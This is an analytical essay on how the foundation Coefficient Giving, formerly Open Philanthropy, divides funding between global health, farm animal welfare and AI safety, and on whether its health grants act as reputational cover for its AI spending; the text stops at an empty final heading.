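Coefficient Giving measures global health grants against the value of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A bar of 1,000x means that each dollar it spends must do as much good as giving that person $1,000. Coefficient Giving assumes that a dollar's value falls in proportion to income, so a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone who earns $500 a year. Giving cash to people that poor would therefore score 100x, a tenth of the bar. For health grants, the 1,000x bar is equivalent to $100 per healthy year, which implies that a healthy year is worth as much as $100,000 given to people who earn $50,000 a year.

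The bar moves mainly with the amount of money available. It was about 1,000x in 2022, but the foundation's assets then fell by roughly half, and in 2023 it raised the bar to about 2,100x. Good Ventures' assets later recovered, but Coefficient Giving lowered the bar only slightly, to about 2,000x, partly because staff had found better uses for the money (*Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026*, 2025). In July 2026, Coefficient Giving halved the bar to about 1,000x and raised the year's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. A grant that saved a year of healthy life for $80 would have missed the bar in June but met it in August.

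There is no comparable public number for AI. Coefficient Giving has a bar for catastrophic-risk grants, and its September 2026 update mentions faster approval for AI grants "clearly above our bar", but it doesn't give a figure. Berger wrote, also without a figure, that the organisation had raised its bar for these grants after FTX collapsed. For example, Open Philanthropy had helped to buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, when money for catastrophic risks seemed plentiful. After FTX's collapse, it judged that the purchase would not clear the new bar and asked the owner to sell.

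### Four explanations for the split

The money could have moved as it did for several reasons, and each would leave a different pattern:

- If Coefficient Giving follows a fixed principle, the shares should stay fairly steady and close to the 2018 targets.
- If it equalises marginal returns, so that the last dollar does equal good everywhere, budgets should change with its wealth, other funders' plans and the quality of proposals.
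- If donor preference decides, budgets should change when the donors' wishes change, even if the opportunities do not.
- If staff and grantees are the limit, a cause should lag behind its intended budget until enough people can make and use the grants, while spare money goes wherever it is easiest to spend.

A fixed principle is the explanation of the split that fits the record worst. Although Open Philanthropy had intended in 2018 to spread major budget changes, especially cuts, over several years, GiveWell's budget fell from $350 million in 2022 to a planned $100 million a year, and later rose from $175 million to $1 billion within seven months. The old target reappeared in December 2025, when Coefficient Giving expected GiveWell's recommendations to receive a little over 10% of its 2026 giving and linked this to the idea of straightforward charity. But it made the grant mainly to equalise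 returns. Berger also valued the extra diversification, while Reid thought the cost-effectiveness comparison already captured the benefits.

Equal returns explain much of the pattern in global health funding. Berger wrote in 2024 that many health opportunities are close to the bar, so a small change in it admits or excludes many grants. Opportunities to reduce catastrophic risks are more spread out, some far above the bar and others far below, so the same change affects fewer of them. The health budget should therefore absorb most of the swings in the donors' wealth. GiveWell's share did fall after the losses of 2022 and rise when the donors expected more money.

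These decisions still depend on rough judgements about how to compare estimates. In 2025, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell reviewed a sample of each other's grants. Their estimates for GiveWell's grants were close, but Coefficient Giving's estimates for its own riskier grants were about three times as high as GiveWell's estimates for them. Coefficient Giving then averaged the two views, updated the share of benefits from health, and changed its conversion between the two organisations' units. This made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better, although the programmes had not changed.

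The bars were also still unequal after the July increase. Coefficient Giving's 1,000x bar corresponds to about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) set GiveWell's threshold at 6 times the benchmark, down from 8. GiveWell was therefore turning down grants about a third better than the weakest that Coefficient Giving would accept. Coefficient Giving said that if the gap persisted, it would consider raising its own bar or giving GiveWell more.

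Donor preference clearly affects the pace of spending. Coefficient Giving wrote that it now deferred more to Good Ventures' long-standing wish to spend faster, because it expected more money in future. Wanting to spend faster does not explain the split, and when the donors' wishes and their staff's advice agree, the two cannot be distinguished using spending totals.

### The test of farm animal welfare

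If Open Philanthropy divided its whole budget to equalize returns, its farm animal welfare grants should show this most clearly, because published estimates of cost-effectiveness are much higher there than in global health. In 2023 Ariel Simnegar calculated that Open Philanthropy had given farm animal welfare an average of 17% of its near-termist money each year. Using research by Rethink Priorities, which Open Philanthropy had helped to fund, Simnegar estimated that cage-free campaigns were about 1,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. Even if the last dollar spent on the campaigns did only a tenth as much good as the average one, it would still do about 100 times as much good as a dollar given to those charities. Simnegar wanted animal welfare to grow over several years towards a majority of near-termist spending.

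On Karnofsky's rough curve of diminishing returns, a 17–83 split would be right if a given sum did about a third as much good for animals as for people. That is very far from Rethink Priorities' estimate. The estimate can be challenged because it measures each animal's welfare against a fixed human value. One commenter objected that this choice of unit largely determined the result.

Emily Oehlsen, who then led Open Philanthropy's health and wellbeing grants, replied that Open Philanthropy's own estimate of the gap between the last animal grant and the last human one was within a factor of ten. Given the uncertainty, she considered this within the margin of error. She said Open Philanthropy kept separate bars for animals and people, tried to equalise returns within each area, and divided money between the two areas by something more like worldview diversification. It had not decided whether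 to equalise returns across them.

Her account fits the figures better than the idea that returns are equal across the whole budget. It also matters for AI, because a rule that keeps money in global health despite an estimate favouring hens by 1,000 to one can do the same when a similar estimate favours AI safety. Critics of both splits are objecting to this rule.

Amanda Hungerford, a programme officer for farm animal welfare, said her team had to turn down projects that would probably do a lot of good, because money spent on one project was not available for another. This suggests that a shortage of good animal charities was not what kept the budget small. Simnegar argued that controversy about the moral status of animals does not explain the difference either, since AI risk was also controversial and still received most of the long-termist money in 2017, 2019 and 2021.

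### How far staff and grantees limit AI spending

Open Philanthropy's AI spending has often lagged behind its stated ambitions. It said the main limit on long-termist spending had historically been the size and number of good opportunities. Between 2019 and 2022, its grants for catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold, while the number of staff making them only doubled. FTX's collapse should then have led to a rapid increase in spending. Berger estimated that the collapse cut expected future funding for the field by more than half, which on his usual assumption made the next grant more than twice as valuable. Yet these grants hardly increased in 2023, and Open Philanthropy concentrated on hiring.

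Open Philanthropy committed about $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, and later said in its annual review that this rate of spending was too slow. One reason was that it had failed to find an experienced outsider to lead the programme. The other was its disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants, which is a judgement about returns. Berger thought the organisation had been slow to notice that better AI models were making safety research more productive.

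Spending rose once the organisation changed how it made grants. In 2025 the technical team published a detailed call for proposals, simplified its approval process and made more than 200 grants. Its annual spending more than tripled, from $46 million to $157 million. But in March 2026 Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because its grantmakers would spend much of their time creating new organisations.

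Six months later, the wider AI budget was on course to almost triple. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Most of the organisation's catastrophic risk grants over $20 million date from 2026. Coefficient Giving says staff time is still the main limit, and it expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, so it can concentrate on the most important.

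The timing supports the claim about staff, since spending stayed low while teams were small and rose after the organisation hired more people and sped up approvals. But the speed of the increase suggests that the organisation's procedures also limited spending. More money became available over the same period, so the records cannot show how much each change contributed. Hiring remains difficult partly because candidates could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies.

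Global health money is easier to spend because GiveWell does much of the research, with a team that grew from 38 to 79 people in two years. Health programmes are also easier to expand than research or advocacy. Coefficient Giving could also pay outside organisations to make more of its AI grants, but Berger doubts that moving grantmakers to another payroll saves much.

Global health also has limits on how quickly it can use money. In December 2025, when Coefficient Giving's commitment to GiveWell was still $175 million, it thought operational constraints would probably prevent GiveWell from spending all of it in 2026. GiveWell committed $418 million in grants from all its donors in 2025, had committed over $400 million more by mid-2026, and expected the year's total to approach or exceed $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's commitment alone could now cover almost all of that, so some of the money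 may reach charities after 2026. In September, Coefficient Giving offered new health funds up to $50 million or more each, because it worried there would be too few fundable plans and capable leaders when more donors arrived.

The donors could instead save some of GiveWell's $1 billion for AI and spend it when there are more grantmakers and organisations to use it. That would help only if good opportunities remained by then, which is doubtful if transformative AI is a few years away.

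## What donors and staff say about who sets the split

Public statements, especially those made when the donors and their staff disagreed, are more useful than spending totals for testing the charge that worldviews merely justify what the donors already wanted.

### Who was supposed to decide

In 2016, Open Philanthropy's programme officers needed Karnofsky and Tuna to understand and agree with the case for each grant in at least half of their grantmaking. For at least 90%, the two had to be able to imagine agreeing if they knew more. Officers could spend the last 10% with only basic checks. So Tuna, one of the donors, helped to choose grants from early on, but up to half of the money could go to grants that had not convinced her.

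Under the 2018 plan, the donors kept the final say on how to divide money between worldviews. Open Philanthropy also explained that year why it would not score every grant on one scale, and its explanation gives critics some support. It expected a single scale to put nearly all the money behind one worldview, and wrote that "we don't want to do this". Some of its reasons were philosophical. Another was that a foundation devoted almost entirely to animals would be much less likely to influence other philanthropists, which has nothing to do with how much animals matter.

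A critic could say the funder was looking for reasons to keep a split it already liked. But people, including philosophers, often reject a principle because they cannot accept what it implies. The 2018 targets set aside half for long-termist causes, which then received less than that in every year with usable figures. This shortfall is also hard to reconcile with the critic's reading, because a justification written to fit the donors' wishes should have matched their spending better, unless those wishes changed.

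Open Philanthropy also spent years studying the beliefs the split depends on. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls joining in 2019, when the organisation was setting up a team to investigate and document the key beliefs behind its choice of causes. The team concentrated on AI, and Carlsmith later led it. An early summary of the hypotheses it was testing was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Open Philanthropy would hardly have needed this research if it had wanted only a cover story. However, a finding that AI is dangerous cannot settle how much weight to give hens or children with malaria, so the donors still had plenty to decide.

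In online discussions of the animal welfare budget, some people argued that the staff were independent because Tuna and Moskovitz mostly deferred to them. One commenter agreed that the couple deferred, but pointed out that they also had a large say in who led the organisation. If donors choose advisers who share their outlook, deferring to them looks much the same as following their own preferences.

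### What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

The clearest disagreement came in 2024, when Berger announced that Good Ventures would leave a handful of sub-causes and would no longer enter new causes by default. Those sub-causes made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking; 5% of the previous year's total was roughly $40 million.

Berger did not publish a list of the changes. A reader who knew of some of them named wild animal welfare, all work on invertebrates (including farmed shrimp) and digital minds, which is research into whether AI systems could have moral status. Berger said his staff had wanted to explore digital minds but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. Two other kinds of AI-related work were restricted: right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy, and macrostrategy, the study of very large questions about humanity's future. Readers did not name technical safety research among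 the affected areas.

Good Ventures said it wanted fewer strategies, ones that its leaders believed in more strongly and had the time and energy to engage with. Moskovitz then spent hours answering critics in public. He wrote that he generally thought the abandoned areas were valuable in expectation, but that every grant also used up energy, attention and political influence, which were "more finite than capital". He gave two examples:

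- Good Ventures' political work made him anxious about retribution, but he believed in it enough to bear that.
- Insect welfare had not convinced him after long thought, and he would rather spend the effort on chickens, cows and pigs.

Critics suggested that Moskovitz could avoid such problems by endowing an independent grantmaker. He had once proposed this himself, but his team persuaded him that it would not work. He gave the example of Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco district attorney. In 2019, Good Ventures had made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin. Many local people still blamed Moskovitz and his wife, although he had not voted for Boudin.

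Moskovitz cared about responsibility as well as public opinion. He did not want to discover that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. He also wrote that he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough, having disagreed too often with how grants turned out. Berger confirmed that Good Ventures had made the decision and had not asked his staff to weigh the costs and benefits. When a critic called this a huge change in how far the staff could follow their own estimates, Berger agreed that the change was "non-trivial" but left open whether it was "huge".

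The episode shows that the donors can overrule their staff for reasons that have little to do with worldviews, but it is weaker evidence about the split. A cut of under 5% could move AI's share by at most five percentage points, and one participant said that money from the abandoned animal work would go to other farm animal grants. Good Ventures also said it did not plan to leave any main focus area.

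But the exits conflict with the idea of a bucket, whose money is supposed to be spent according to its own worldview's standard. One commenter thought that methods of stunning shrimp before slaughter were among the most cost-effective ways to help animals. If that is right, an animal-inclusive bucket should pay for them, even if the donor finds chickens easier to defend. Moskovitz in effect treated his attention as a second budget, one not divided into buckets, and made AI safety a high priority within it. He wrote that AI safety deserved more of Good Ventures' attention then, and that it already kept him more than fully occupied.

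Good Ventures partly reversed course in October 2025. Berger wrote that it was open to funding work on digital minds again and would consider right-of-centre AI policy and macrostrategy case by case. He didn't think this changed much in practice, because his organisation now worked with more donors.

### Habryka, Muehlhauser and the dispute over reputation

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong. In *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode Timothy Telleen-Lawton co-hosted, he argued that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. He said that grants then had to be *obviously* safe for Moskovitz's reputation, and that those whose safety took some explaining were hard to make because staff did not talk to Good Ventures often enough to argue for exceptions.

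The hosts called the episode one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end. Habryka also has a personal stake, because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding all of Lightcone's programmes except LessWrong.

Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance and policy, had given a different picture in late 2024, in a post correcting what he called misconceptions. He wrote that most guesses about why the organisation had declined a grant were wrong. Often the staff liked a project but thought another funder suited it better, as when a policy group outside the United States might do better with local money. He described Good Ventures as one of the most open and flexible AI funders that Open Philanthropy advised. Open Philanthropy also advised more than 20 other philanthropists, and in the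 past year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them to work on catastrophic risks. Some of that money went to groups that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding.

Muehlhauser added that his team regularly recommended right-of-centre policy work to "several funders". A reader noticed that he had not named Good Ventures among them. Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre advocacy, though he thought the boundaries were fuzzy and might change. In his view, a shortage of promising proposals held this work back more than a shortage of money.

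Muehlhauser confirms Habryka's claim that the restriction existed but disputes how much harm it did. Neither man is neutral about the harm, since Habryka lost funding and Muehlhauser's work relied on Good Ventures. One of Muehlhauser's critics thought Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. Open Philanthropy later reported that other donors had given about 15% of its 2024 total. The figures are not quite comparable, because the critic left out grants that other donors would have made without Open Philanthropy's advice.

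Readers of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* also argued about whether "reputation" was the right word. One noted that Moskovitz had repeatedly rejected it as an oversimplification, and thought he also felt morally responsible for grants he had no time to examine. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had objected to particular misreadings while confirming the broad picture. The choice of word matters little to the question of who sets the split, because moral responsibility, stress and bad publicity are all burdens on the donor, and under a worldview's own standard they would count only if they reduced the good that the grants did.

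### Why Good Ventures had to wait to spend faster

The statement that accompanied the surge in health spending in July 2026 is some evidence that the donors don't use their staff only to justify decisions they have already made. If Coefficient Giving now defers more to Good Ventures' wish to spend faster, it deferred less before. For years, the donors accepted a slower pace than they wanted, apparently because their advisers recommended it.

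Berger and Otis Reid, the two executives whose views the statement describes, disagreed about whether diversification was a reason to give GiveWell more. They still agreed to add $825 million to the year's commitment, so the decision did not depend on worldview diversification.

A split can therefore shift a lot without anyone changing their mind about a worldview. This weakens the claim that worldviews determine the shares, but it does not mean that donors' tastes determine them.

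### The donors as AI investors

Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, now builds AI models. He also invested in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, he took part in two of Anthropic's first funding rounds, and in November 2025 he and Tuna moved $500 million of the stake into a nonprofit vehicle. The page puts his whole stake at 0.8% to 2.5% of the company, which is a rough outside estimate, not a disclosed figure.

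Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026 and closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. If the estimate were still right then, the stake's value would have fallen from $14–44 billion to $8–25 billion. Even the low end of that fall, about $6 billion, is nearly as much as Coefficient Giving has given away since it started.

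In July, Coefficient Giving had warned that much of the funding it expected from Good Ventures and others depended on "some extremely volatile assets". It did not name the assets, but Anthropic's shares fit the description. It added that the volatility was a good reason to speed up spending, and that the expected money might never arrive.

These holdings create a conflict of interest, though it is hard to say how they would affect the AI budget. Grants that lead to strict regulation could lower the value of an AI company, while grants that train researchers could help it hire. The nonprofit vehicle should prevent the couple from profiting personally from the shares it holds, but a higher share price would still give them more to donate.

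The conflict is more likely to affect which AI grants get made than how much AI gets overall. A funder with money in Anthropic might go easy on the company or favour policies that suit it. An investor who pays for policy work attracts this suspicion in any case. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes a White House adviser and his staff with ties to a nonprofit funded by "a major investor in Anthropic". Some people called this a conflict of interest because the staff later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported.

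Muehlhauser's post offers some evidence against the suspicion. He wrote that the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks and taking inadequate precautions, that several grantees regularly criticised the companies, and that others proposed rules nearly all the companies opposed. But he wrote this two years before the stock market debut, when much less money was involved. Funding critics is a harder test now that some safety researchers regard Anthropic as an opponent. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, as saying that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". If Coefficient Giving funds critics of Anthropic as readily as critics of OpenAI, the holdings are probably not distorting its choices much.

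### More donors, and where their money comes from

Coefficient Giving says it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, more than double the previous year's amount. This weakens the couple's veto, because staff can ask other donors to fund projects that Good Ventures declines. But Muehlhauser warned that these donors turn down most of what his organisation recommends.

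Moskovitz welcomed the prospect. In the 2024 discussion he wrote that his apparent power came from the lack of other funders, not from formal control, and that he would happily leave the board or enlarge it to dilute his vote. Habryka doubted that this would be enough. He expected staff to keep protecting Moskovitz's reputation even when spending another donor's money, and thought that a new donor with more than about $200 million should hire some of the staff away and start a separate organisation.

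However, more donors could make the overall split less principled, because many have already chosen a cause. Worldview diversification can guide only donors who ask how to divide their money.

Much of the new money may also come from AI. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values those shares at $112 billion at the IPO price. Spread over 20 years, that would be $5.6 billion a year, more than twice what Coefficient Giving is likely to direct in 2026. But the pledge is voluntary and revocable, according to the company's filing, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. Many employees also cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

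More donors of this kind would reduce the influence of one couple's tastes but tie more of the budget to one company's share price. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Coefficient Giving and other likely recipients are well aware of the FTX precedent.

### Telling principle from preference

The usual reply is that donors may spend their money as they choose. One participant in the 2024 discussion observed that everyone else on Earth gives less to his favourite causes than Moskovitz does. That is a good answer to anyone who claims a right to the money, but it does not address whether donors' stated reasons are their real ones. Accuracy also matters to people outside the foundation, because some choose careers based on what it will fund. If they know that Good Ventures will not support a field, they can look for another funder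 or earn money to support the field themselves.

A better reply is that one person can hold several worldviews. Tuna and Moskovitz may be unsure how to weigh animals, the global poor and the risk of catastrophe, and splitting the budget is a sensible way to act on that uncertainty. Worldview diversification also requires someone to judge how credible each view is, and the people who own the money are natural candidates. Donors follow the rule if they set the shares by how credible they honestly find each view, but not if they set them by what is pleasant, convenient or easy to defend, as Moskovitz says he did with part of the 2024 list.

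Even without a formula, the rule limits what a foundation can do. It forbids a foundation from giving everything to AI while it finds other worldviews credible, and from giving AI risk nothing. But AI shares of 20% and 60% could both satisfy it, so donors have a lot of room to decide how large the AI share should be, which is the question critics of the AI budget care about.

Statements will probably not settle how they use that room. Moskovitz wrote that he had chosen to be "less legible" because every explanation gave critics more to attack. Other evidence would be more informative:

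- **Staff estimates beside final budgets.** If Coefficient Giving published the shares its staff recommended before the donors decided, anyone could see how often the donors changed them, and in which direction.
- **Commitments made in advance.** The organisation could say which developments in AI would raise or lower that worldview's share, and by roughly how much. A later change that matched would be hard to explain as taste.
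- **Advice to donors with no favourite cause.** If the staff recommended the same split to them as to Good Ventures, the couple's particular wishes would explain less of it.
- **A lasting fall in AI shares.** The donors would have less to give, and a principled funder would cut wherever the last dollar did least good. If AI grants escaped the cuts without a better case than the health and animal grants that shrank, preference would be the likelier explanation.

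## Whether global health giving serves as cover for AI spending

Some critics think a foundation's global health grants serve largely to give legitimacy to its other spending, including on AI safety. A foundation that paid only for AI safety would be easy to dismiss as a technology billionaire's hobby. If it also pays for malaria nets, journalists, politicians and potential recruits may take its warnings about AI more seriously. On the critics' account, effective altruism promotes malaria nets to the public while its most committed members put their money and effort into AI.

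The charge could be true even if donors give to health sincerely, since they could still base the amount on how much respectability they need. That would still be damaging, because a funder who follows worldview diversification should base the amount on how credible it finds the case for global health.

### One vocabulary for two audiences

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, makes the most detailed case. As a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, she followed the movement's online discussions for four years without taking part. She collected more than 12,000 texts and based the study on 4,836 of them, mostly from 2006 to 2022. Of these, 1,197 came from three members' forums, and the rest included organisations' websites, tax forms, grant announcements and podcasts. She recovered deleted pages from web archives. She did not interview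 members because the Centre for Effective Altruism, which coordinates much of the movement, coaches them on speaking to outsiders, and she expected their forum posts to be more candid.

Gleiberman argues that the movement uses the same words to mean different things to different audiences. To the public, impartiality means caring about people who live far away, which supports giving to the world's poorest. To committed members, it mainly means caring about people who will live far in the future, which supports preventing extinction. The movement likewise uses "cause neutrality" to persuade a newcomer to give to malaria nets instead of a local animal shelter, and later to AI safety instead of malaria nets, so that each step seems to follow from a principle the newcomer has already accepted.

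Some members openly recommended keeping poverty in the foreground. In 2011 a leader of Giving What We Can, which asked people to pledge a tenth of their income to fighting poverty, told a student that a new careers service was right to talk publicly about lives saved and to tell committed members about existential risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that sending money to Africa was the only thing immediately recognisable as good. The same year the blogger Scott Alexander, who supports AI risk charities, agreed that people like him should "be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces".

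Gleiberman also shows that existential risk was an early concern, although many journalists assumed it was a late distraction from poverty. Toby Ord was already a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute when he thought of Giving What We Can in 2007. By 2011 Nick Beckstead was writing a doctoral thesis on existential risk while presenting himself in the media as focused on global poverty.

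This is good evidence that influential members worried about the movement's image and that some wanted poverty to be its public face. It is weaker evidence of how common that attitude was, because the study relies on quotations rather than counts. Gleiberman also gave priority to posts by leaders and to discussions of outreach, where talk about image is most likely. Her quotations include some dissent. The blogger Ozy Brennan urged effective altruists to name the cause they thought best, and a 2019 guide for members warned that mentioning only uncontroversial causes could mislead people.

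Gleiberman sometimes reads her sources more harshly than their words justify. She writes that Habryka's only reason for continuing to support other causes was to preserve the public's perception of the movement. But he wrote in 2021 that his *primary* reason was to avoid breaking "implicit promises" to the outside world. Keeping a promise is different from protecting an image, and someone who worries about breaking promises is worried about the same deception that critics allege.

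The larger difficulty is that forum posts do not determine how a foundation spends its money. The movement and the foundation do overlap, and Muehlhauser, for example, ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, before he joined Open Philanthropy. The critics also seem to be right about what committed members believe. Commenting on Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023), Lifland judged from surveys that most highly engaged members and leaders put catastrophic risks or other long-termist causes first, with AI the most common choice. Yet Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, gave about 70% of its funding through 2022 to its health and wellbeing portfolio.

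### Bait-and-switch and shell games

Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, draws heavily on Gleiberman's work but makes a harsher accusation. It calls the movement a Trojan horse and alleges that its founders planned from the first day to mislead donors and new members. Gleiberman wrote that she did not doubt anyone's sincerity, and her evidence does not establish such a plan.

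"Bait-and-switch" also describes donors' experience poorly, because donations to the Against Malaria Foundation did pay for nets, as advertised. The term fits some recruits better. Techdirt quotes Sam Hilton, who had organised local groups, as saying in 2020 that his careers adviser at 80,000 Hours seemed to have a hidden agenda to push him into AI. But Gleiberman quotes a member who came for GiveWell's charities, took several years to accept the case for reducing existential risk, and "never felt duped".

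deBoer, in *The Effective Altruism Scam 2.0*, calls the movement a shell game for a different reason. He thinks its admirable parts, such as preventing malaria, need no special philosophy, and that the parts peculiar to it, such as its fixation on apocalyptic AI, are not admirable. People should therefore keep the malaria prevention and drop the philosophy. Applied to a foundation, his argument means that nobody should think better of an AI grant because the same donor buys nets.

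In *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games*, Alexander replied that when people tell him they wish effective altruists would focus on nets instead of AI, he asks whether they give to nets themselves, and they almost never do. He wrote that people who believe AI is dangerous have told him they spent ten hours on a spreadsheet trying to choose between a malaria charity and an existential-risk charity, then gave up and donated to both. These are anecdotes, but they describe donors torn between two causes, the situation worldview diversification is meant for. The anecdotes do not answer deBoer's main point, since a donor can be sincerely torn and still be wrong about AI.

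### What the foundation said about its image

In the 2016 essay, Karnofsky listed reputation among the practical benefits of funding a variety of causes, after his arguments about expected value and fairness. He wrote that some people questioned Open Philanthropy's motives because it worked in areas unusual for philanthropy, and that including causes with a more obvious appeal would make it "easier for casual observers (such as the press)" to understand its values. He thought this could make a substantial long-term difference to its brand and credibility.

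Karnofsky went further in Open Philanthropy's 2018 post. He saw some appeal in explaining the bucket for straightforward charity as "clear, costly, credible signaling of the right values". He thought a version of himself who had spent less time thinking about subjects like AI risk would instinctively distrust him if he gave nothing substantial to people in need. The bucket could therefore help the organisation connect with the kind of people it hoped to reach.

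He also had a reason that did not depend on what other people thought. He wanted to be ethical by many different standards, and he would not have felt he was doing that if he gave almost nothing to proven ways of helping the poor in order to save money for speculative projects such as AI work.

The other four board members, including Tuna and Moskovitz, who had the final say, generally did not share the signalling argument. The clearest evidence for the charge is therefore one person's partial explanation for about a tenth of the money. A critic who replies that donors rarely admit to buying respectability needs evidence from what the donors did, because the statement does not show that they had this motive.

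### Signalling and concealment

A signal is honest if it leads people to believe something true and would still work if they knew the sender's motive. Someone who repays a loan early, partly to build a reputation for reliability, is reliable, and the lender would still think so after learning the motive. Concealment works only while the audience lacks a fact that would change its mind.

By this standard, Karnofsky was describing an honest signal. A donor who spends hundreds of millions of dollars on bed nets probably cares about the people who sleep under them, and Karnofsky published his reasons. The 2011 advice to talk publicly about lives saved and tell committed members about existential risk is closer to concealment, because it relied on newcomers not knowing what the leaders thought most important.

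Philosophers call a moral view esoteric if people who hold it sometimes have reason to hide it. Sebo (2024) tentatively suggests that effective altruism is partly esoteric, because people who want to do the most good have to think indirectly and choose nearer aims that serve that goal. But a funder can pursue a nearer aim openly, for example by saying that it funds malaria nets for several reasons, including to earn trust.

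An honest signal can still mislead people who read too much into it. Paying for bed nets shows that a donor cares about the poor, but not that the donor's forecasts about AI are sound or that its AI grants do any good. The signal is also weaker when the sacrifice is small. If the AI programme lacks the staff to spend more this year, a large health grant takes little away from it in that time.

### What the public knows about effective altruism

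Global health grants can serve as cover for AI spending only if people notice them. In a 2024 survey of US adults, Rethink Priorities found that only about 1% were aware of effective altruism, which means hardly anyone in the general public has an image of the movement for the grants to improve. The charge is more plausible for smaller audiences that matter more to AI policy, such as officials, journalists and students at leading universities.

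In the same survey, people rated global health above most of the movement's other main causes, which include AI risk, so a foundation that funds both might gain some prestige from global health. But Rethink Priorities also estimated that about 69% of adults would rather support donations to cancer research than to global health and poverty, so a foundation seeking popularity in the United States would do better to fund cancer research. Global health is also an odd choice for reassuring Republicans about AI, because the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' ratings is moderate for global health and small for AI risk.

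Whether learning about the AI work reduces support is a separate question. *Pulse 2024*, a report on the same survey, asked people who had never heard of effective altruism to read a short description and say how they felt about it. The description emphasised reasoning, evidence and cost-effective charities, and listed several causes together, including global poverty and factory farming, so the answers cannot separate the effect of AI from that of everything else. A better test would describe a funder's malaria grants to everyone, mention its AI grants to half of them, and compare how much each group trusts the funder. If the group told about the AI grants trusted the funder much less, the health grants would be protecting the AI work only while people did not know about it.

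Evidence about new members is more direct. According to Gleiberman, the movement's own 2017 survey reported that newcomers usually start with poverty and branch out to other causes later. This is consistent with the idea that poverty work draws people in and leads them to AI, but also with people simply hearing new arguments and changing their minds. Some of those who preferred poverty may also have left, which would make changes of mind look more common than they were.

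### Testing the charge against the grants

If the health grants were cover, we would expect the donors to give only enough to impress people. Karnofsky's 2018 plan comes close to this. He called his interest in straightforward charity "threshold-based", meaning that he would get all he wanted from it once the amount felt significant, and he thought less than 1% would clearly be too little. GiveWell's recommendations received close to his 10% target in 2024 and 2025, but several times that share in 2021, 2022 and 2026, which is far more than a donor would need to give just to look generous.

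The projects do not look chosen for publicity either. When Coefficient Giving announced the increase, the recent grants it described included $10.2 million to add iron to wheat flour in India, at about $0.17 a person. Another $6.3 million pays to give infants in Burkina Faso an antibiotic twice a year, because a large trial found that mass treatment cut child deaths by about 14%. Both grants are sensible on cost-effectiveness grounds, but few newspapers would cover them prominently.

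A critic could answer that a funder needs more cover for a bigger AI budget, and that covering $1 billion for AI takes about $1 billion for health. But if a critic can say this about any amount of health giving, no grant record could be evidence against the charge.

The donors have also been open about their AI spending, though we would expect them to keep it quiet if the health giving were meant to distract from it. Open Philanthropy named AI a priority in 2016, and Coefficient Giving now publishes annual totals for its AI work and advertises its growth. It even said that it was rapidly scaling up its work on transformative AI when it announced the $1 billion for health.

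Gleiberman's attempt to check a property purchase is better evidence of reticence. In April 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism bought Wytham Abbey, an Oxford event venue that Open Philanthropy later asked it to sell. That October, Gleiberman asked the centre to confirm the purchase. It asked why she wanted to know and stopped replying once she explained, so she got the title deeds from the public land registry. Open Philanthropy funded the purchase and renovation with a grant of about $22.8 million, which it published in February 2023, ten months after the centre bought the abbey. However, it was the centre that stopped replying, not Open Philanthropy, which has often published grants late in other fields too.

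Finally, if health giving is cover for AI spending, it should fall once AI risk is respectable enough not to need cover. GiveWell's budget did shrink after 2022, as governments and many more researchers were starting to take AI risk seriously, but the fall followed a drop in the donors' wealth, and AI did not take over the budget at the time. In 2026, with AI risk far more prominent, the commitment to GiveWell rose to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving attributed the increase mainly to the money it expected and its aim of equalising funding bars, and did not mention reputation.

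The explanation based on wealth and returns accounts for both the fall and the rise. The cover explanation accounts for only the fall, unless we also assume, for example, that attacks from the AI industry have made respectability valuable again. That is possible, but I would want to see some sign of it in what the donors or their staff wrote at the time.

The critics have a stronger case about effort than about money. Because GiveWell does most of the work on its own recommendations, Coefficient Giving probably puts much more effort into each dollar of AI spending than into each dollar it sends through GiveWell. This is weak evidence about motive, because a funder that cared equally about both causes would also delegate the one for which it had a trusted partner.

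### Sincere giving that still lends cover

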